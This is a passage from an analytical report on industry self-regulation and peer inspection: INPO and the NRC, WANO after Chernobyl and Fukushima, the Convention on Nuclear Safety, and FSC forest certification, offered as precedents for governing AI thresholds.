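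INPO's admirers have not proposed it as a substitute for government. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the oil spill commission, wanted a similar body for the oil industry "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority". Ellis wrote that self-regulation is neither perfect nor sufficient.

### A fault that both missed

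On 5 March 2002 workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a nozzle, and the acid had eaten into the steel. The cavity was about 4 by 5 inches across and 6 inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and only the vessel's stainless steel liner was holding in the reactor's pressure at that spot.

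NRC inspectors concluded that signs of corrosion had been visible since at least 1998. Boric acid and rust particles had clogged filters, and deposits had built up on the air coolers and the lid. The NRC's brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force found that the damage was preventable, and that the NRC, the plant and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other reactors. The Energy Department's summary, *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, adds that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had.

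The task force blamed the industry as a whole, so INPO's failure is only an inference. But one of INPO's main jobs is to spread operating experience between plants, which it does worldwide with the World Association of Nuclear Operators, a body built on the same model. The warning from two similar cases of corrosion in 1987 did not prevent a third.

Davis-Besse also shows that two inspectors may provide less protection than expected if they tend to miss the same faults. If INPO and the NRC each had a 10 per cent chance of missing a fault, and their misses were independent, both would miss it only 1 per cent of the time. If their misses came mostly from a shared belief, such as that a kind of fault is too rare to look for, both would miss it close to 10 per cent of the time. Engineers with similar training who study the same reports are likely to share some blind spots.

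### Why the fleet's record cannot isolate INPO's effect

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. By 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years, Claims Journal reported. Utility officials gave INPO much of the credit. *Changing Business as Usual* adds that emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that collective radiation rates fell to about a sixth of their level in the 1980s. The country has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979.

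INPO probably contributed something to these large improvements, but it is hard to say how much. American utilities all joined at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they can in the chemical industry. They also cannot isolate INPO's effect by comparing plants before and after joining, because other changes followed Three Mile Island at about the same time. The presidential commission on the accident had also asked for strict rules from a reformed regulator, and utilities gained decades of experience with the same machines.

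A researcher might learn more by comparing plants within the regime. For example, INPO accredited training programmes at different dates, so one could check whether plants improved after accreditation. However, well-run plants probably gained accreditation first, which would bring back the problem of self-selection. INPO's grades would be more useful, since quick improvement after a plant's grade fell would suggest that peer pressure worked, but INPO keeps them confidential.

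The academic study that supporters cite is a simulation. In 1998 Humera Khan, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a computer model of how information flows through INPO and linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output in the simulation. The result shows how INPO could improve performance, but it depends on Khan's assumptions about how much utilities learn from INPO and does not measure INPO's effect on real plants.

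Time spent running is also an imperfect measure of safety. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less often, so safer plants usually run more, but Davis-Besse kept running while its lid corroded. Utilities would also want their plants to run more even without INPO. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Firms therefore had a strong reason of their own to want this improvement, as they did with the falling accident rate among Responsible Care members.

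The absence of a major accident is limited evidence of safety. About 100 reactors running for 45 years gives roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If the true risk were one major accident in every 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 15 years across the country, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. The record rules out a very high accident rate, but it cannot distinguish one accident in 5,000 reactor-years from one in 50,000, which is the range where INPO and the NRC both hope to make a difference.

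The nuclear record is encouraging on the effect premise, but the effect is unmeasured. The evidence on coverage is much stronger, because INPO has covered every operator for more than forty years.

### Training: from a private programme to a binding rule

The government formally relied on INPO in one field, training. After Three Mile Island, where the operators had made mistakes, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 gave the NRC twelve months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" establishing training requirements.

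In February 1984, NRC staff drafted a rule requiring each utility to work out what a job required, train people for it, and test whether the training had succeeded. INPO had already begun to accredit training programmes on its own, and its retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, told the NRC that a rule would "end the march to excellence". Industry representatives argued that utilities would settle for the legal minimum and safety would suffer. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky, replying to similar lobbying over operators' experience, said the industry did not seem capable of policing its members. *Training and Qualification*, the NRC's own history of the dispute, records these exchanges.

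The industry largely got its way in March 1985, when the NRC published a policy statement that endorsed INPO's accreditation and put off any rule for two years while the utilities kept their promises. The industry faced a threat from Congress, where Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had introduced a bill that January to set up a national academy for training nuclear staff. INPO opened its own academy by September, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. Pate said he would publicly name utilities that missed INPO's deadlines. NRC staff observed the accreditors and audited programmes at eight utilities, and in 1988 the agency declared the arrangement effective and kept it.

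Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued because the policy statement was not binding. A court dismissed its first case in 1988 on grounds of timing. On 17 April 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in its favour in a second case. Chief Judge Wald (1990) wrote that the question was whether the NRC had to issue mandatory requirements or could simply encourage good training. The court held that "requirements" in the statute meant something compulsory, as it does in many other laws, according to ELR's summary, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990). It told the NRC that "nonmandatory suggestions" were not enough.

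The Justice Department argued in a Supreme Court brief, *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc., Petitioner v. Public Citizen, et al* (1990), that the ruling was a mistake. It said that Congress had allowed guidance as an alternative to regulations, and that the appeals court was making the NRC "intrude on a highly effective, industry-developed program". Four appeals judges had also disagreed with the ruling on the merits. One of them, Stephen Williams, had suggested that the NRC could write regulations that kept most of the flexibility it wanted. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in November 1990.

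The NRC followed Williams's suggestion. Its commissioners rejected a first draft as too prescriptive, and in April 1993 the agency issued a short rule, 10 CFR 50.120, that made INPO's existing training method compulsory. INPO-accredited programmes counted as complying. Ten years earlier, Congress had asked for action within twelve months.

Utilities with accredited programmes had to change very little, but their legal position was different. Until 1993, a utility that let its engineers' training decline would have broken a promise to its peers and might have drawn an NRC order aimed at it alone. After that, it would have been breaking a general rule. Control room operators already came under a separate licensing rule. As part of the process, INPO's accreditation criteria went into the NRC's public document room, so outsiders could read the standard the industry was meeting.

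The NRC delegates accreditation to INPO, and NRC staff observe accreditation visits and the accrediting board's monthly meetings. If the board withdraws a programme's accreditation, the utility is not automatically breaking the law, because INPO's standard is higher than the legal one. The NRC asks for an explanation, sends inspectors if it finds a serious safety problem, and can issue orders.

The court was interpreting one sentence of one statute, so its ruling does not prevent governments from relying on private regimes in general. But the case shows how the argument that a private programme is working can hold off a binding rule even after a legislature has asked for requirements. INPO still accredits training more than thirty years after the rule, which counts against Wilkinson's prediction, although the NRC had fitted the rule closely around INPO's programme.

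### Fewer federal inspections, and newcomers outside INPO

On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted to cut its baseline inspections, the routine checks that every operating plant receives whatever its record. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total cut at 38 per cent of inspection hours, including changes from 2025 and changes to security inspections. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, by Morgan Lewis, a law firm with nuclear clients, gives separate figures of about 38 per cent for safety and 50 per cent for security. At least two resident inspectors will stay at each plant.

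Engineering inspections had taken 280 hours a year at each plant. The NRC's staff proposed replacing them with a single yearly inspection of 175 hours. The commissioners approved the new inspection, but only once every three years, and asked for a review of it after two years. If it still takes 175 hours, the average would be about 58 hours a year, a fifth of the old figure.

The NRC gave several reasons, including better technology, a 2024 law, an executive order from President Trump and the industry's improved performance since 2000. It also said that inspections in some areas had found very few problems. Morgan Lewis lists INPO among the causes of the improved performance. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

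Good performance is a sensible reason to inspect less only if it would continue with less inspection. The plants achieved their record while the NRC was inspecting them at the old rate, and Short and Toffel's finding that close surveillance makes firms keep their promises may hold for reactors too. A decline could also be harder to notice, because the NRC has changed its criteria so that inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance. A plant's record may therefore look cleaner even if its condition is the same.

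The cuts rely on INPO less formally than the training rule does. In training, the NRC observes the private checkers and has a procedure to follow if accreditation fails. No comparable arrangement links federal inspection hours to INPO's evaluations, which remain confidential. If INPO became less strict, the NRC would have to find out from INPO itself, resident inspectors or a worsening record.

At the same time, INPO's coverage may not stay complete. Dozens of companies, many of them start-ups with founders from Silicon Valley, want to build new types of reactor. The Energy Department chose nine of these companies for a pilot programme that aimed to have reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Camacho found that by April only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year, three others did not rule out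 joining, and four either did not reply or did not say.

The one-in-nine figure overstates the gap. INPO's supplier programme had 11 members in April, including established manufacturers such as Westinghouse, and another seven companies had signed confidentiality agreements with INPO. A company with only a design on paper has no operators to evaluate. The supplier programme is also separate from the membership that every utility with a plant holds. But several start-ups intend to own and run their reactors, and they would then be operators outside the regime unless they joined.

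They also lack some of the conditions that Ellis thought had made INPO possible. They compete for the same investors and customers, and each sells a different design. None of them was operating reactors at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have not seen INPO improve a plant's reliability and are more likely to regard it as red tape. Shared fate still gives the established utilities a strong reason to want the start-ups in INPO, since an accident at a start-up's reactor could damage them all, but it gives the start-ups a weaker reason to join. Insurers may give them a stronger one, because they use INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

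Glotfelty, an adviser to the start-up Aalo Atomics, gave another reason for waiting. He said Aalo could not commit to INPO's framework until it understood how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. The NRC was still developing that oversight, and Morgan Lewis expected that the new reactors might not have resident inspectors. In September the NRC proposed a wider overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

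Developers have started new reactors without waiting for either body. POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reported that five new designs had achieved a sustained chain reaction between June and early November. It is unclear how many of their builders have joined INPO since April. If some stay out, researchers will at last have American reactors outside INPO to compare with those inside it, though the two groups will also differ in age, size, design and federal oversight.

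## Peer inspection across borders: the World Association of Nuclear Operators

After the Chernobyl accident, nuclear plant owners extended INPO's method to the rest of the world through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members include operators in the United States, Russia, China and Iran, and no world regulator can shut a plant whose owner ignores WANO's advice. WANO is therefore a closer test than INPO of whether peer pressure works without a state to enforce it, although its members still answer to national regulators. The hard case is Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where reactors melted down in March 2011 after WANO had reviewed it twice.

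### How WANO works

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. The accident convinced operators that they could no longer manage safety only within their own companies and countries, according to WANO's *Our history*. A little over a year later, executives from 29 countries met in Paris, and nearly all backed an international safety body. That body, WANO, held its first meeting in Moscow in 1989.

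Zack Pate, the INPO president who had pressed the owner of Peach Bottom to change its management, helped to create WANO and later chaired it. In May 2002, shortly before he retired, he answered questions from the commissioners of the American regulator, the NRC. The transcript, *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002), is a frank account of WANO before Fukushima. Regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo did most of the work, and a London office co-ordinated them. All 32 countries with operating plants took part.

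WANO ran its first trial reviews in 1992 and 1993, and members accepted peer reviews as a regular programme only in about 1995. Even then the reviews were voluntary. When a team of about 16 visited the Loviisa plant in Finland, which uses a Russian design, nine members came from WANO's Moscow region and worked with the operators in Russian. The rest came from the other three regions. Reviewers judge a plant against criteria closely matched to INPO's and report its strengths and what it should improve. Pate thought about half the benefit came from the plant's own preparations before the team arrived.

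The report stays within WANO, but a member may choose to show it to its national regulator. Pate believed that many, perhaps most, did so.

### What INPO had and WANO did not

WANO began without several of the features that made INPO strong, and added only some of them after Fukushima.

| Feature | INPO | WANO in 2002 | WANO after its post-Fukushima reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of reviews | About every two years | Goal of every six years, voluntary | Every four years, mandatory, with a follow-up visit halfway |
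| Ratings | Every plant, from 1 to 5 | Only on request, in about a quarter of countries | A confidential number after every review |
| Accredited training | Yes | No | Not among the reforms |
| Insurance | The insurer can see the grades, and a utility that left would risk its cover | No link that Pate described | Not among the reforms |
| Regulator to turn to | The NRC, which can close a plant | National regulators, some of them weak | The same, plus an exchange of information with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body |

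Pate told the commissioners that regulators in some countries, which he would not name, lacked independence or authority. A plant in one of those countries had less to fear from its regulator if it ignored its reviewers.

One commissioner, Edward McGaffigan, recalled that INPO had got the attention of Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago utility, by writing to its board, and he asked whether WANO would ever do the same. Pate said that WANO would rarely go beyond its confidentiality policy but had done so once, after reviewers found "really troublesome situations" at Chernobyl's Unit 3, which was still running. WANO's board asked the plant's owner to send a summary of the report to the IAEA, and it informed the safety representatives of the G-7 governments. The American vice-president, Al Gore, then wrote to Ukraine's president to encourage improvements. The toughest measure Pate cited was thus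 to inform governments, and the pressure on Ukraine came from one of them.

The everyday pressure on operators comes from comparison with their peers. Plants report figures such as unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses to a central database, and each operator can see where it ranks. Pate said that operators in the bottom half worked hard to move up and often contacted better-performing plants themselves. A combined index of these figures for the lowest quarter of reactors rose from 42.5 in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001.

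The improvement is large, but as with INPO, nobody can say how much of it WANO caused. The figures also come from the operators. The NRC's chairman had just heard foreign regulators say they suspected that plants might manipulate such data. Pate answered that WANO had found errors but none that looked deliberate.

Nine years later WANO's managing director gave a less flattering account in a summer school talk, *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate 2011). Performance had levelled off over five years, and the gap between the best and worst quartiles had not closed. Twenty-one stations had missed the goal of a review every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. About 30 reactors, roughly 7 per cent of the world's total, submitted no event reports for others to learn from. WANO nominally covered every operator, but its actual coverage depends on who takes part, and a plant with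 something to hide has the most reason not to report.

Members also neglected the lessons that WANO did circulate. In 2010, 62 per cent of the most important events were directly related to experience the industry already had.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was a member of WANO. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) lists two reviews of Fukushima Daiichi by WANO before the accident and two by the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, a domestic industry body, but none by the IAEA. WANO had also reviewed the company's head office.

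These reviews mainly produced findings about operations, maintenance and radiation control, and TEPCO acted on each one. But the company doubted how seriously its nuclear division had taken them. A review or audit was always under way, and follow-up inspections disrupted normal work, so staff seemed to focus on avoiding findings instead of learning from them. TEPCO had good reason to present itself as reformed by 2013, but the admission was embarrassing, and any regime of repeated inspections could have the same weakness.

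The plant failed because of a weakness in its design. The tsunami on 11 March 2011 disabled nearly all the safety equipment, including the power supplies needed to cool the reactors. In reactors it built later, TEPCO had put the emergency power equipment for each safety system in a separate place. It did not make this change at the older reactors, apparently because many staff thought the work would be enormously expensive and unnecessary.

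WANO's reviewers were unlikely to press that point, because they focused on how people ran the plant. Pate had told the NRC in 2002 that peer reviews took "only a minimal look at design basis", the set of hazards a plant must be built to withstand, and should do more. In August 2011, Felgate still listed some role in design among the likely changes.

Better reviews might not have been enough, because TEPCO could have refused a team's advice to move the equipment and WANO had no penalty to impose. Japan's regulator could impose penalties. After TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had covered up problems in inspection records, the regulator ordered Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi to shut down for a year. Yet it had not made the company protect the plant adequately against a tsunami. As at Davis-Besse, state and private inspectors both missed the danger, so having a second inspector helped little. Fukushima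 therefore does not show that state inspection would have succeeded where private inspection failed.

Good operating figures may have made the danger harder to see. INPO (2012) wrote in its lessons from the accident that improved performance had created great confidence in the industry's ability to protect the reactor core in any accident it had anticipated.

### What WANO concluded and changed

On 17 March 2011, six days after the tsunami, WANO asked its members to check how they would cope with a flood, a loss of all power or an accident worse than their plants' designers had assumed. By August the operators of every commercial reactor outside the two Fukushima plants had answered. They reported 218 cases in which equipment needed after an earthquake might not survive one, and 203 in which emergency procedures needed work. WANO obtained this worldwide check without a treaty, but the check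 also uncovered hundreds of faults that years of peer reviews had left in place.

WANO's board then set up a commission of 14 people under Tom Mitchell, the head of a Canadian utility. All came from the industry, and one represented the Japanese institute that had reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice. They were asked to recommend changes to WANO, not to establish why its reviews had missed the danger. At a meeting in Shenzhen, China, in October 2011, members unanimously approved the commission's five recommendations. WANO said the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and, to some extent, design, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*.

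Those gaps cover much of what went wrong at Fukushima, so WANO could say it had not failed only if it judged itself on the narrower job it had been doing. Felgate asked the summer school "Did WANO fail?" in 2011 and again a year later, and left the students to answer.

*Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012) sets out the 12 projects that the recommendations became. WANO extended its reviews to the neglected subjects, held them every four years instead of every six, began to grade plants and promised to review every member's head office. Members largely did as they had agreed. Dalrymple, who interviewed WANO's new leaders for a trade magazine in 2013, reported that staff numbers would rise from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400 by 2014, and that no reactors were still failing to report events. By 2018 every member had had a head-office review, and WANO was giving each plant a score comparing its safety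 with that of the rest of the world's industry (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018).

This is good evidence that a private body can reform itself after a disaster. But it covers only what WANO did, and nobody has shown how far the reforms reduced the risk of another accident. Design was the hardest part of the reforms. In 2013 WANO had still not settled which aspects of design it would examine, and said it had to be "very thoughtful and selective".

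#### Penalties and secrecy

Before the Shenzhen vote, Felgate had expected members to become more accountable for their obligations, and WANO's chairman, Stricker, had proposed follow-up on those "not fully participating". Kearney (2011), in *WANO expands scope of activities*, reposted an industry digest that said sanctions would apply for non-compliance but did not specify them. None of the 12 projects is a penalty. WANO may have private ways to punish a member, but outsiders have no record of them.

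A case in South Korea shows how much the system still depended on plants reporting honestly. In February 2012, about three months after the vote, the Kori 1 reactor was shut down for refuelling when it lost all alternating-current power for 12 minutes and cooling for 19 minutes. The station manager concealed the event from both the regulator and the company's head office. A peer reviewer relying on the plant's reports would not have learned of it either.

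WANO also kept its reports secret. In June 2012 its president, Vladimir Asmolov, said it should publish them. Jacques Regaldo, who became chairman the next year, told Dalrymple this would not happen soon, because "people say things differently when they know what they say is public". Regaldo would not release the results of WANO's reviews of its own offices either.

His argument has some force, since the reviewers need staff to admit mistakes. But the operator is not bound to secrecy, so it can announce a favourable result and keep quiet about a poor one. In July 2026 the Russian state company Rosatom publicised a review of its floating nuclear plant by a team from WANO's Moscow Centre, which reportedly ranked the plant level with Russia's top units (World Nuclear News, *Peer review of floating nuclear plant*, 2026). Readers could not compare that result with the reviews that operators had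 not publicised.

WANO still works with strict confidentiality, and every operating reactor is a member, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026). TEPCO co-hosted its general meeting in Tokyo that September. WANO keeps troubled operators as members, so others can advise them, but this means giving up the threat of exclusion.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

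Governments adopted a treaty on the same subject, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in June 1994, five years after operators founded WANO, and it came into force in October 1996. It now has 98 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Each must have nuclear safety laws and a regulator, and must meet general duties on matters such as siting, design and emergency planning (IAEA guidance, 2024).

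States report on how they have met these duties, and other parties read the reports and ask questions about them at periodic meetings. The IAEA calls this a "non-coercive peer review mechanism" and the treaty an "incentive" convention. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, the treaty has no provisions for verification. It also sets no penalties for a state that falls short. In 2015 the parties held a conference to consider amending the treaty, but they instead adopted the IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015), a statement of principles.

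In some ways the treaty is weaker than WANO. Its reviewers question officials about a written report, while WANO's reviewers spend time inside the plant watching people work. The treaty did not protect Japan either. Japan was a party in 2011, but its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

The treaty still does things that a private association cannot. It places the duty on governments and requires them to have a regulator, which addresses the weakness that Pate noticed but could not fix. It also gives a voice to countries that have no reactors but could suffer from a neighbour's accident, whereas WANO's members are mainly the companies that run the plants. The NRC's chairman had come to Pate's 2002 briefing from one of the treaty's review meetings, where other countries had questioned him closely about American oversight. A government that signs can expect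 such questions every few years, and leaving a trade body would not exempt it from them.

Neither instrument can force a plant to close. Only a national regulator can, so the treaty's most useful contribution may be requiring states to have one. This contribution is modest because a state can comply on paper only. Researchers would also have difficulty separating the requirement's effect from that of national politics.

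### Where governments would not co-operate

WANO's defenders can point to its work in countries that official channels did not reach. In 2002 the NRC's chairman said that his agency had not been dealing with India on nuclear matters, and he asked Pate how it might resume contact. WANO had stayed in contact with India, and the head of India's nuclear power company sat on its board. Iran joined in March 2002 while it was building the Bushehr reactor. WANO took no position on whether Iran should build it, and in 2011 reviewed safety there before the reactor started up.

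WANO also does work that government bodies do not. Ken Ellis, its managing director in 2013, said the IAEA could not offer WANO's pre-start-up reviews or technical support missions, and Regaldo said regulators had no comparable worldwide community. WANO's reviewers, unlike the IAEA's, had at least visited Fukushima Daiichi.

This is a real achievement, and a treaty with strict penalties might have kept some of these countries away. But the achievement is in sharing knowledge, which usually benefits the operator that receives it. Moving the emergency power equipment at Fukushima would have cost TEPCO a great deal for protection against a rare event, and much of the benefit would have gone to people living nearby. WANO's success in sharing knowledge is weak evidence that, without a regulator, it could get operators to pay for safety measures when much of the benefit goes to others.

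The war in Ukraine has tested how far nuclear operators can stay apart from their governments. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022, while Ukrainian staff continued to run it. WANO's board resolved that no member station should become isolated from the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*. That July the closed Chornobyl plant moved from WANO's Moscow Centre to its Paris Centre and remained a member (Chornobyl NPP, *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, 2022). World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia* reported that a Russian decree claimed control of Zaporizhzhia in October, and that WANO's London office was still working out how it could help the staff.

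## Private rules where a treaty failed: forest certification

Environmental groups and timber buyers founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) after governments failed to agree on a forest convention at Rio, when many tropical countries were not enforcing their forest laws. Governments have still not concluded a convention. Nuclear operators, by contrast, founded WANO when national nuclear regulators already existed, and a treaty followed five years later. Forest certification is therefore the closest precedent for AI thresholds without a treaty. It has improved how some companies log, but most certified forests are in Europe and North America, while campaigners had most wanted a treaty for the tropics. In Indonesia, most timber exporters accepted outside checks only when the government made them compulsory.

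### From a failed convention to a label

In 1989 several environmental groups, with British government support, asked the International Tropical Timber Organization, a body of countries that produce or use tropical timber, to introduce a label for timber from well-managed forests. Kern (2004), in *Global governance through transnational network organizations*, reports that the organisation did not respond, so the groups began work on their own label. They discussed it with timber companies in California in 1990 and then sought support in ten countries. The treaty's failure at Rio brought them more allies, and 126 participants from 26 countries founded the FSC in Toronto in 1993.

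Several governments put resources into the private FSC label instead of banning imports of tropical timber, because a ban could be challenged under trade rules, according to Liu's *The government's roles in transnational forest governance*. Governments have no vote in the FSC, but their support helped it from the start.

By 2000 the FSC had ten principles and 56 criteria that spell them out. The first principle is to obey national law and international agreements. Others protect workers, indigenous peoples' rights and forests of high conservation value. National working groups adapt the principles to local conditions, and Sweden's was the first to have its version approved, in 1997. Where a country has no version, auditors adapt the international one.

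Auditors from an accredited certification company visit the forest, consult people who live nearby and list the faults the owner must correct. A certificate lasts five years, with an inspection every year. Each sawmill, paper maker or furniture factory that handles the wood needs a separate "chain of custody" certificate, so that a shop can trace a labelled chair back through certified firms to certified forests.

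Unlike the American chemical association in the first decade of Responsible Care, the FSC system has punished offenders. An auditor withdrew a Ukrainian forestry enterprise's certificate after finding serious breaches, and the FSC temporarily suspended a Dutch certification company.

Forest owners seek certificates mainly because buyers want them. Environmental groups worked to create that demand. WWF, the conservation group that did most to launch the FSC, helped to organise companies willing to sell certified timber into networks that had almost 900 members by 2002, while other groups threatened boycotts. Home Depot, a do-it-yourself chain, became the largest seller of FSC products in the United States after the Rainforest Action Network organised boycotts against it.

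In Poland, this pressure came from abroad. Polish shoppers took little interest in certified wood, but Poland exported a lot of timber to Britain, where demand for certified wood was growing. By May 2003, 64 per cent of Poland's forest was FSC-certified. The Polish state owned all of the certified forest, so one of the FSC's greatest early successes came from a government's decision to join.

### Rival labels

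Anyone can create a label, and the forest industry soon created its own. American and Canadian companies backed national schemes. In Europe, the forestry sector launched the Pan European Forest Certification system in 1998–99 as a direct response to the FSC. It later changed its name to the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) and became an umbrella for national schemes, including the North American ones. By May 2003 it covered 47.3 million hectares in Europe, while the FSC covered 36.8 million worldwide.

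Kern judged the PEFC's criteria less strict than the FSC's. Some of them only repeated national forest law, and environmental and social groups had less influence over them. But small landowners had a fair complaint that an FSC audit costs a family with 50 hectares far more per hectare than it costs a company with 500,000, and many of them chose the PEFC.

Competition between labels could push standards either way. If shoppers cannot tell the labels apart, a forest owner can choose the least strict one and still get most of the commercial benefit. Kern feared that this confusion would weaken the market pressure on which both schemes depended. But a less strict label may attract owners who would otherwise have joined no scheme. *Not seeing the forest for the trees?*, a study of Swedish certification, therefore judges a scheme by both the strictness of its standard and the area it covers.

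Suppose a strict label cuts damage by 30 per cent on 1 million hectares, and a lax one cuts it by 10 per cent on 4 million. The lax label prevents more damage, equivalent to fully protecting 400,000 hectares, compared with 300,000 for the strict one. But if the owners of half that 4 million hectares would have chosen the strict label had it been the only one, the lax label has done harm overall. Without it, the strict label would have covered 3 million hectares and prevented damage equivalent to fully protecting 900,000, compared with 700,000 for the two labels together.

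In Sweden, large companies and northern owners preferred the FSC, while small owners in the south built a PEFC scheme. The two schemes' requirements there have since become very similar. In Chile, according to *The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses*, both the FSC and the industry's own label encouraged companies to obey the law, and the FSC also encouraged them to go beyond it. Companies that already had the industry label made further changes under the FSC, so for at least some firms the weaker scheme seems to have been a step towards the stronger one. However, neither label resolved long-standing conflicts over indigenous land claims and workers' rights.

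### Where the certified forests are

Forest certification would have to reach the tropics above all to meet the coverage premise. *Effectiveness and Economic Viability of Forest Certification* (Wolff and Schweinle, 2022) gives the totals for 2021, and *Timber certification as a catalyst for change in forest governance* (Savilaakso, Cerutti and colleagues, 2016) gives an earlier figure for tropical forest.

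| Date | Scheme | Certified area | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | FSC | | 83 per cent in North America and Europe |
| 2014 | PEFC | | 93 per cent in North America and Europe |
| February 2016 | FSC | 187 million hectares | About 20 million hectares of natural tropical forest |
| 2021 | FSC | About 230 million hectares | The two schemes together had about 4 per cent of their area in subtropical Asia and Latin America |
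| 2021 | PEFC | 330 million hectares | (as above) |

Some forests hold both certificates, so adding the two totals for 2021 counts those forests twice. Even with this double counting, the sum is 560 million hectares, about a seventh of the world's forest.

The FSC's certified area has probably changed a lot since then. The FSC had certified nearly 39 million hectares in Russia by 2015, but it barred Russian and Belarusian timber from carrying its label after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

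Tropical forest owners have had less reason to seek certification. It costs more in the tropics relative to what it earns, and Savilaakso and colleagues add that the criteria are complicated to meet. Many tropical countries use most of their timber at home or sell it in Asian markets where buyers seldom ask for a label. Auditors also cannot resolve corruption or disputes over who owns the land.

A timber label also has little influence on people who clear forest for something other than timber. Farming is a leading cause of deforestation, and a rancher who burns trees to make pasture has no timber certificate to lose. Even if the FSC had certified every logging company in a country, much of the deforestation there could have continued. A convention between states could have restrained ranchers too, but only if governments had enforced it.

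### What certification changed in the forest

Self-selection is a problem here too, because owners who already manage their forests well can get certified with few changes. The best studies correct for it with matching and before-and-after comparisons, as studies of Responsible Care did.

#### Mexico

Mexico had one of the world's highest deforestation rates in the 1990s, and by 2015 it had the third-largest number of FSC certificates in the developing world. In the working paper *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) used satellite images to track forest loss, in plots 30 metres across, from 2001 to 2012. They studied 64 forest holdings that had been certified at some time and 2,946 that never had. They matched each certified holding with four uncertified ones in the same region that had a similar predicted chance of certification,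 and also compared each holding with itself over time.

*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found that certification had no detectable effect on deforestation, as did an earlier version of the paper.

The result is unsurprising given the history of certification in Mexico. Early efforts concentrated on communities that already managed their forests well and left out those with serious deforestation or illegal logging. Blackman and colleagues examined more than 1,000 corrections that auditors had demanded from 35 Mexican holdings and found that most concerned minor procedural matters. At least 100 holdings had obtained certificates since 1996, but most had given them up.

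The study could still have missed a modest benefit. Only 64 holdings had ever held a certificate, and the researchers measured forest loss across whole holdings even though some certificates covered only part of one. Tree cover also does not show whether loggers treated workers, streams or wildlife better.

#### Chile

In Chile the main threat to natural forest was its conversion to pine and eucalyptus plantations. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) compares three private schemes that forbade this. The first was the FSC, and the second was CERTFOR, a label that the industry's trade association developed with several quasi-governmental agencies. The third was the Joint Solutions Project of 2003, in which two large forestry companies promised ten environmental groups that they would stop clearing natural forest on their land. It followed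 a campaign that included an advertisement in the *New York Times* urging Americans to buy only FSC timber from Chile. Another company made a similar agreement in 2007.

Heilmayr and Lambin matched properties in each scheme with similar ones outside it, and compared how the conversion of natural forest changed between 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. Across all three schemes, participating properties converted natural forest 2 to 23 per cent more slowly than they otherwise would have. Owners in the sample had been converting a little over 2 per cent of their natural forest a year. The table shows the results for properties in only one scheme.

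| Scheme | Who shaped the rules | Estimated change in yearly conversion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| FSC | Companies and environmental groups together | −0.87, with a margin of error of 0.37 |
| Joint Solutions Project | Companies and environmental groups, after a hostile campaign | −0.51, with a margin of error of 0.30 |
| CERTFOR | The industry, without environmental groups | No significant reduction |

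The scheme that the industry wrote without its critics reduced forest loss the least. The FSC's stricter rules may explain this as well as its collaboration with critics, because it also limited certificates for plantations that owners had created by clearing natural forest. FSC properties were also losing forest more slowly before they joined, and matching can only partly correct for that.

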